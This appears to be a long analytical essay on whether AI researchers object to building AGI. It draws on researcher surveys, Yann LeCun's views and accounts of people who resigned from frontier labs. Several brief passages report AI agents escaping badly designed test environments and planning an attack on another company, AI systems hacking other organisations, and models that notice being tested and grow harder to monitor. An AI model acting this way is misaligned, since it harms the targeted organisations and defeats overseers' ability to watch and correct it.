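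Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "general". The dispute matters little to a lab that wants to match people at most cognitive tasks, since that doesn't require a machine that can do everything imaginable. The paper's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem also matters little to such a lab. The theorem shows that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems, but most of those problems contain no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them.

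Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. Such a system would learn to outperform people at anything important they can do, and to do useful things they can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Speed of learning is easier to measure than AGI, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important. The proposal would also give the whole field a new guiding goal, which the paper on the six traps advises against.

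Meta's behaviour probably also contributed to LeCun's departure. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company had recently appointed another chief scientist for its new superintelligence lab and laid off some senior directors in LeCun's old research group. But he still wanted Meta as a partner, and he told Forlini (2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He might have stayed if Meta had given him the money and freedom he wanted for world models. A researcher who refuses to help build machines that outperform people at most work would have nearly as much reason to refuse AMI Labs as OpenAI.

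### What recent results settle

Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun warned in January 2026 that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026). Results since then are evidence against his warning.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky,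 quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI had already released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June.

Anyone who avoided the labs because they expected language models to have stopped improving by now was wrong about that. LeCun's position is harder to test, because he accepts that these models handle symbols well, and mathematics and code consist of symbols. A computer can also often check answers in these areas, which makes it easier to train a model by trial and error. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to check how well a model comforts a patient or runs a school.

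The Hugging Face break-in is more of a problem for LeCun, because he had said his new systems would plan complex actions. He told Forlini that the agents were doing what people had asked, in badly designed test environments. Poor design may explain how they got out, but not how they planned an attack on another company. In late November he still maintained that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, according to the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网, 2026). Even if he is right, the labs could still succeed, because they also train models on images and reward them for completing tasks.

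The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) about sceptics who name a feat that would change their minds, then name a harder one once AI achieves it. LeCun could answer this complaint by committing to a test in advance. One candidate, which Goldfeder and colleagues discuss, is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2010 challenge for a machine to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Regular success at such tasks by systems built mainly from language models would be much better evidence against him than another theorem.

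The same results do little to settle whether AGI is a clear or worthwhile goal. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but said it did not mean AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had to guide the work. That doesn't follow under Google DeepMind's definition, which only requires a system to match people at most cognitive tasks, since no person had proved the hypothesis without AI either. Two people could agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree about whether Claude is AGI, which is the confusion the paper on the six traps describes.

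The proof gives some support to both sides of the argument about goals. Alpöge and Claude succeeded at the kind of specific, checkable problem that the paper recommends. But Claude is a general model, not a specialised theorem prover, which counts against LeCun's claim that specialised systems will win. General systems can also use specialised ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a general system asked to play chess could download a chess engine.

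Mathematicians also disagree about how much they value the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is so long that people can barely read it, and that many mathematicians want proofs to explain why something is true. A researcher who wants reliable answers has more reason to join a frontier lab than she did a year ago, but one who went into science to understand things might admire the result and still prefer to work elsewhere.

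## How many researchers share these objections

Few AI researchers say that nobody should ever build AGI. In a small survey that Severin Field published in 2025, 7% of respondents chose that answer. Many more researchers think industry has too much influence over what the field studies, or don't want AI to develop as fast as possible, but someone can hold either view and still be content at a frontier lab.

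### What worries researchers most

The largest of the surveys is *What are AI researchers worried about?*, from University College London (UCL). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted on a public archive since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 questionnaires that people started, but its analysis covers only 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

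Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. These answers are hard to interpret, partly because the UCL team didn't define AGI. Respondents may have disagreed because they expect today's methods to fail or because they think governments could stop the labs, and those who agreed may still dread the result. Belief in inevitability still matters here because it is the usual justification for joining a lab despite the risk.

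The team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 replies into about 50 categories, assigning each reply to as many as three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in universities and industry.

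Some of the categories resemble the four objections to AGI:

| Objection | Closest worries, with the share of replies mentioning each |
|---|---|
| AGI harms marginalised groups | Bias (4.5%), inequality (3.8%) |
| AGI is a zero-sum race | Jobs (7.1%), concentration of power (3.9%), speed (1.6%), rivalry between countries (0.2%) |
| AGI could be catastrophic | Alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), disempowerment (1.0%) |
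| AGI is the wrong scientific goal | Hype (5.1%), the direction of AI research (0.9%) |

These shares add up to 35.5%, so at least 64% of the replies mention none of these worries. Even 35.5% is a generous estimate of support for the objections, because the question was about AI in general, and a respondent who fears mass unemployment may want better benefits for the unemployed rather than an end to AGI.

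Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Almost everyone agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, though women placed more importance on this than men did. A large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. Far more researchers are therefore concerned about unequal harm than the 4.5% who named bias, but few put it first.

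People who thought AGI inevitable also had different worries from those who disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the main worry for 2% and 10%, respectively. This suggests that the fear of catastrophe and the complaint that AGI is a confused goal appeal largely to different researchers, as one would expect, since people who doubt that AGI can be built have less reason to fear it.

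Opinions about the pace of AI development are less favourable to the labs. About four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed. But rejecting the fastest possible development is a modest position that even a lab leader such as Sam Altman could accept.

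A majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Margaret Mitchell and others make a similar complaint, that a narrow group chose AGI as the field's goal. However, a researcher could object to the industry's role while approving of what the companies decided. When the UCL team asked how governments should change their funding, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

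Researchers at firms and universities mostly gave similar answers. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of people in industry supported requiring companies to get creators' explicit permission before training on their work. People in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main concern, and almost none named the environment. "Industry" here covers every kind of firm, and only a small fraction of the people in it can have worked at a frontier lab, which may explain why they named hype more often than one would expect if companies attract believers.

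Respondents generally liked AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. People with that view could either accept or decline a job at a lab.

### Pursuing AGI directly, or never building it

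Most of the UCL questions were about AI in general. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members more directly about AGI as a goal, in a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. The report's description of the survey does not include a response rate.

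O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Given a choice of priorities, 77% preferred "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

The 77% is weak evidence of majority opposition to the labs' goal, because hardly anyone would say they want AI with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Even a lab head such as Dario Amodei could choose the first option. The 23% are more informative, because they put AGI first even when the alternative sounded so reasonable. The answers show that most respondents don't regard AGI as an end in itself, though they may still think it worth building.

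Other answers to the same survey support this milder reading. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought that if private companies developed AGI, it should be under public control. Public control would be a drastic change for the frontier labs and would address the fear that AGI's owners would have too much power, but someone would still be building AGI.

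The percentages may also be based on fewer than all 475 respondents. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. The report warns about self-selection in the answers on robots and other physical AI. If respondents could also choose whether to answer the questions on AGI, those answers would come disproportionately from people with a particular interest in it.

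One respondent complained that graduating students "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now". The remark came in answers about ethics and safety and does not mention AGI, but it is one of the few comments in these surveys about where researchers go to work.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked the most relevant question, which is when we should build AGI. It offered four answers: as fast as possible, soon but not as fast as possible, eventually but not soon, and never. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This definition is narrower than OpenAI's, but the labs are certainly trying to build AI that meets it.

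Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Their answers were as follows.

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon | Eventually | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Safety researchers | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Other | 29% | 29% | 43% | 0% |

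Although 111 experts took part, the percentages in the table all fit a total of 86 answers to this question, which would make the 7% who chose "never" six people, five academics and one person in industry. Even if the 86 had been a random sample of all AI researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. There are too few answers to establish a difference between academics and industry, since one more "never" from industry would have doubled its share to 14%.

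Those who answered "never" differed most clearly from the others in their views about control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.8 for the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon. Across the survey, people who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner, while people who thought of it as an agent that might resist control preferred to wait. The few outright opponents in this sample therefore seem to have worried mainly about catastrophe, though Field's statements gave them little opportunity to express other objections, such as harm to marginalised groups.

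None of the eight safety researchers chose "never", and six chose "eventually". The group was small and came mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, but these were the people most familiar with the danger, and they wanted delay rather than abandonment.

The 42% who chose "eventually, but not soon" may matter more for frontier labs than the 7%, because the labs are trying to build AGI within a few years. Someone who wants AGI in 2060 doesn't object to the goal in principle, but has good reason to refuse a job whose purpose is to achieve it by 2030. Together the two groups made up almost half of those who answered. Many of them might still take such a job to slow the work down or make it safer, so almost half is an upper limit on the share who disagree with the timing strongly enough to stay away.

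Field suggests that scepticism about the danger may come more from ignorance than from disagreement. About 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI probably read more about it. Field also gave respondents short readings about AI's dangers, including one by Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed, which suggests that explaining the arguments would not lead many more researchers to object to AGI.

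*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that AI researchers also disagreed, on average, with the view that developers should never build AI that has experiences of its own. They disagreed more strongly with a government ban, but wanted developers to prepare safeguards now.

### One worry or one probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has been asking researchers for forecasts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two leading conferences. The 2023 round, held in October, had 2,778 from five conferences and a journal. About 20,000 researchers were invited to the 2023 round, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so around 14% took part.

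The researchers asked respondents to imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity. The median answer for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out between those two surveys and respondents had come to expect such machines sooner.

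More than a third of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction, but only 3% in the UCL survey named it as their main worry. Both results can be true because a person's main worry need not be the only risk they take seriously. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to help criminals. They would all report a serious risk of extinction if asked for its probability, but they might all name crime as their main worry, because they expect it soon and know what it looks like.

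The two kinds of question also prompt people differently. A blank space lets people write what comes to mind unprompted, while a question about extinction raises an idea they might not have thought of that day and then requires a number. Someone who considers extinction unlikely but can't rule it out may write 5% without having a real estimate in mind. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, has a similar objection. He thinks the framing itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

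Some of the difference also comes from how the researchers grouped the answers. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single question, while the UCL team counted existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control as three separate categories. Combining them would raise the figure from 3.4% to as much as 8.4%, depending on how many replies fall into more than one category. Karanam acknowledges that, for this reason, the 3% "doesn't tell the full story."

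AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of eleven future scenarios deserved, without asking for probabilities. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Inequality came fifth with 71%, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, just below bias. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought at least substantial concern was warranted. The ranking is much like UCL's, but the level of concern is far higher because respondents could express concern about every scenario.

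O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and say that asking for probabilities reveals little about their uncertainty or the variety of their views. The first criticism is fair. Building AI does not make someone good at forecasting, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide. In 2023 their respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction deserves little weight.

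The wording of the extinction questions had little effect on the answers. AI Impacts asked one group of respondents about human extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, and 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. It asked a separate group only about extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI, and 51% did. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since loss of control is only one of several ways AI could cause such a disaster. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that many respondents were expressing a general level of alarm rather than calculating a probability.

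The second criticism is weaker. The probabilities reveal a great deal of disagreement, both between respondents and within individual respondents' views. In 2023, 64% thought that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both possible, and nearly half of those who expected AI to do more good than harm still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues also read too much into their result when they offer it as a "corrective" to AI safety's concern with long-term risks, because people can reasonably support work on a danger that isn't their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

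Neither kind of question measures opposition to AGI. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may think that the benefits justify the risk or that refusing to take part would change nothing. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster. Answers also depend on the wording. More respondents opposed than supported UCL's statement that AI should develop "as quickly as possible", but AI Impacts, which offered milder options, found slightly more people in favor of speeding up than slowing down.

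Julian Michael and others surveyed language researchers in 2022. They asked whether it was plausible, not how probable it was, that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 people took part, about 5% of the 6,323 in the target group.

Women and members of under-represented minorities were more likely than other respondents to agree that such a catastrophe was plausible. Those groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is some evidence against the suspicion that catastrophe mainly worries comfortable people. These respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. Its wording includes catastrophes in which AI stays under human control, such as one caused by a government that trusted a bad system with its weapons. Someone who has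 seen institutions rely on faulty software might find that easy to believe.

### Who answered, and when

Between 86% and 96% of the people invited to the UCL, Field and AI Impacts surveys gave no usable answers, so the results could be skewed if these people differ from those who did. AI Impacts found that most of the groups of researchers it compared responded at similar rates. That makes demographic differences less of a concern, but it can't rule out differences of opinion between respondents and nonrespondents within each group.

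Even a moderate difference in response rates could distort a small share such as Field's 7%. Suppose people who think nobody should build AGI are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about AI's dangers. Then the share among everyone invited would be less than 4%. If they are half as likely to answer, perhaps because they regard such surveys as part of the hype, it would be about 13%.

Even if only 3% of the 165,226 authors the UCL team identified thought that nobody should build AGI, that would still be about 5,000 people. Many would be students or occasional co-authors whom no frontier lab would try to hire, so the number is a poor measure of how much talent the labs lose.

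The surveys are also out of date. Tech Brew points out that the UCL team collected its answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents thought AI would more likely than not need over ten years to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three years later, in November 2026. The AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling up current methods also predate most of this progress.

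Researchers have probably changed their minds since then, and the UCL results give some idea of how. If more of them now think AGI is inevitable and the old pattern still holds, more will worry about losing control of AI and fewer about hype, and the scientific objection will lose supporters. But the same pattern would predict more support for developing AI quickly, so greater fear of catastrophe might not lead to more opposition to AGI.

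None of these figures comes from asking researchers whether they have turned down a job at a frontier lab because of its goal. Some surveys ask people what would make them resign or refuse work, but opinions about AI's risks are weak evidence of what someone did with a job offer. Field's results don't show whether the six people who answered "never" had refused to work at a lab, or had ever had the chance.

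## What researchers who left have given as their reasons

People who publicly leave frontier labs rarely say that AGI itself is the problem. Of ten prominent departures between 2020 and 2026, five were about how one company behaved, three were about the race between companies, and two were about something else. Nobody in these cases said they left because AGI should never exist. Quotation marks in the table show a person's own words.

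| Who left | Company | Date | Stated reason | Next job | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | 2020–2021 | They had their own vision of how to develop AI safely | Founded Anthropic | One company's conduct |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's risks | None; public speaking | Something else |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | OpenAI was close to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails" | Runs a non-profit that forecasts AI progress | One company's conduct |
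| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Alignment research at Anthropic | One company's conduct |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Late 2024, public in January 2025 | "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside" | Independent writer | The race |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" | Planned to study poetry | Something else (unclear) |
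| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear | One company's conduct |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | June 2026, public in July | "I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" after a military contract | None by July | One company's conduct |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" | None; left the industry | The race |
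| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | September 2026 | "AI has the potential to kill us all" | BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety | The race |

The last column depends on what would have had to change for the person to stay. Better conduct by their employers might have kept Leike or Turner, but it would not have kept Coxon, who thinks no company can behave well enough while the others are racing. An objection to the race is also about conduct, but that of the whole industry, so only a law or an agreement that covers every lab could resolve it.

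The table leaves out Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Alex Hanna, whose disputes with Google were about research freedom and treatment at work. It also leaves out Yann LeCun, who left Meta to pursue much the same goal by another method.

### Leaving OpenAI to build AI more safely

The first group to leave OpenAI over its direction founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. OpenAI had announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who have their own should go and pursue it.

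According to TIME, insiders founded at least three AI companies because they thought they could build superintelligent AI more safely than irresponsible competitors. OpenAI was the first, followed by Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and wanted to keep it out of the market so that it would not get "stuck in a competitive rat race". TIME adds that each new company has so far only sped up the race. People who leave a lab to start a rival may object strongly to their old employer's conduct, but they are unlikely to object to the goal of building superintelligent AI.

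Leike's case is similar. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of its computing power to that problem, but Leike said his team struggled to get what it needed, TIME reports. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached "a breaking point", according to Nolan. He then went to Anthropic to help lead the same kind of research, which strongly suggests that he objected to OpenAI rather than to AGI.

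Sam Altman thanked Leike and promised to do more. Three months later he said that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise was looser than the original, because the company could keep it by testing current products while giving superintelligence research far less than a fifth.

### Kokotajlo and the count of safety staff

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Goldman that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what researchers could publish. In November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman and then took him back, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said the crisis "sort of sealed the deal".

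Kokotajlo also described OpenAI's opposition to California's AI safety bill as a betrayal of "the plan that we had as of 2022". That plan was to build AGI under rules. AI companies would test their models for long-term dangers and make voluntary commitments about what to do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and legislators could then use the results as a template. Kokotajlo regretted not leaving OpenAI sooner, but he didn't regret joining and thought he had probably done some good there. Someone who believed that nobody should build AGI would find it harder to say that about working at OpenAI.

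His estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 is the closest thing to a statistic about these departures. The drop from about 30 people to about 16 is 47%, but both numbers are approximate. The share would be 39% if the staff fell from 28 to 17, and 53% if it fell from 32 to 15. In the reply that Goldman quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but gave no figures.

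The estimate also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, and Kokotajlo apparently counted the members who moved to other teams as remaining. He did not count staff working on the safety of existing products, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI lost half of its safety staff. He also did not compare the figure with turnover in the rest of the company. Losing almost half a group in a few months is a lot in any business, but OpenAI's rivals were hiring, and some other teams may also have lost many people.

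Kokotajlo suspected that the people who left mostly shared his worries, but at least one gave a different reason. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who appears on Goldman's list, wrote when he moved to Anthropic in August 2024 that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work. He added that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. He may have said this out of tact, but if it was true, the count of 14 includes at least one person who was not "giving up" in the way Kokotajlo described.

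### Hinton, Sharma and the danger of guessing

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and later won a Nobel Prize, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, having come to expect general AI much sooner than he used to (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He wrote at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on his employer. He also told interviewers that, at 75, he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Better safety tests would not have kept him at Google, and he did not ask the company to give up AGI.

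Sharma's reason is harder to identify. He led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, which thanked him for his research and said he had not been its head of safety. In a two-page resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril", which Tech Brew's *One exit after another* says he attributed to "interconnected crises" and not only to AI. CNN calls the letter cryptic and says it mentions Anthropic only vaguely and does not explain why he was leaving. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he had seen how hard it is to live by one's values "within myself, within the organization", and in society at large.

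Sharma may have resigned because he rejects AGI, Anthropic's compromises, or a way of life. His plan to study poetry fits all three, and an employee at a hospital or a newspaper could have written most of what the press quoted from him. Journalists often list him among people who resigned over AI safety, which is a natural reading because he worked on safety and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Lichtenberg, for example, compares his warning with Coxon's and Leike's.

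Researchers who believe AI is dangerous may still leave a company for other reasons. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021. He explained that year that he wanted to do more theoretical work on alignment, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. Two years later he put the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at up to about 50%, according to Fortune (2023), but by his own account this danger was not why he left.

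### Advertising and weapons

Hitzig and Turner both objected to a particular business decision. Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in a New York Times essay when the company began putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people have told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI says that it will label advertisements and that they won't influence the answers. Tech Brew quotes Hitzig's reply that advertising "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Her objection would also apply to a company that sold a popular chatbot but wasn't pursuing AGI, and OpenAI could have met it by charging for subscriptions instead.

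*'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. His campaign began in January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department responsible. It soon widened to military AI. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which would permit autonomous weapons and the mass profiling of civilians.

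Turner describes trying for months to change Google's position from inside. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. More than 600 employees then signed a letter against classified AI contracts. Google still signed a deal in April, with restrictions on weapons and surveillance that Turner says are not binding.

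Turner would have stayed for at least a few more months if Google had refused the contract. He says he had also begun to think in February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, so the contract may have affected the timing of his departure more than his decision to leave. His account doesn't suggest that he opposed building AGI, but he did connect the contract to the risk of catastrophe. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive AI system is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Turner expects the military to run Google's models on isolated computers where, by default, nobody with the right training will read that text.

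In July, when there was no wave of other resignations, Turner named the military contract as his reason for leaving. Two months later, Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, wrote that Turner had stood down over "similar concerns" to Coxon's. Turner does share some of Coxon's fears, and wrote in September that many AI researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But anyone counting resignations by reason from the September coverage would have put him in the wrong group.

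### Coxon's two resignations

Coxon is the clearest example of someone who first rejected one company's conduct and then the whole race to build AGI. He is British, resigned at 27, and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Most of the other people in the table worked on safety or policy, but Coxon made the models more capable, which is the work critics of the labs most want people to stop doing.

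He first worked at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic in 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that he moved because of Anthropic's reputation for safety (quoted in Queally, 2026). When he moved, he still thought a careful company could do this work responsibly. He later wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

He found that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and worked earnestly on safety, but he resigned after four months. In his view, Anthropic is "locked in a race to get there first" because its staff believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. He now thinks that no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

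Coxon's posts sound like an accusation of misconduct, since he wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly". He was milder in interviews, telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected that it eventually would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that Coxon did not call the safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure the companies are under. The two positions are compatible if a company can be irresponsible by taking part in the race, however careful it is from day to day.

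It is less clear why Coxon changed his mind within four months. In February, some three months before he started, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that pausing alone would hand the industry to less cautious rivals, and Coxon says its staff make much the same argument now. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, reports that he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, and that no single breakthrough made him leave.

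He seems to have been influenced more by what he saw at work and in the news that summer than by Anthropic's policies. He told Axios that models had become harder to monitor as they improved, and that their awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also mentioned recent incidents in which AI systems hacked into other organisations. A researcher could have accepted Anthropic's bet in May and rejected it in September, even if Anthropic hadn't changed, because the danger seemed closer by then.

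Coxon's objection falls between rejecting a company's conduct and rejecting its goal. He already thought Anthropic's staff were sincere, so a kinder or more careful Anthropic would not bring him back. He might return if an agreement among governments or the companies slowed the work down, even if Anthropic kept its goal, whereas someone who rejects AGI outright would not.

He asked his colleagues to consider a similar choice, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call to follow the departing researcher's lead, but his colleagues could call for different conditions without resigning. Two of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported the departing researcher's account of the danger within a day and kept their jobs.

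Turner and Coxon differed most sharply in their views of Anthropic. In February the Pentagon threatened the company, which refused to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. Turner concluded that when profit and pressure met ethical commitment there, "ethics won". Less than two months after he published that, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Turner wanted a company to keep its word to a customer that could punish it, as Anthropic had, while Coxon wanted a company to stay out of the dangerous competition that Anthropic was founded to join.

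### Chughtai and Engels

Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, resigned six days after Coxon left Anthropic. Kanchwala reports that he warned that alignment research was falling behind and asked companies to slow their race, be more open and coordinate on a pace that society could safely absorb. He also said he was optimistic that AI could still develop safely, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng. His optimism and his call for a slower pace suggest that he did not want to prevent AGI altogether.

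His former colleague Josh Engels left in August to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Engels liked his job at DeepMind and declined offers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes him one of the few people publicly known to have refused a frontier lab. He objected to companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, before anyone knows how to make it safe. But he thinks a safe version could bring enormous benefits. He said he moved because so much is at stake, and he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are good enough. He seems to have refused the offers mostly because he thought he would be more useful elsewhere, rather than because he rejected AGI.

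### Who speaks, and what it costs them

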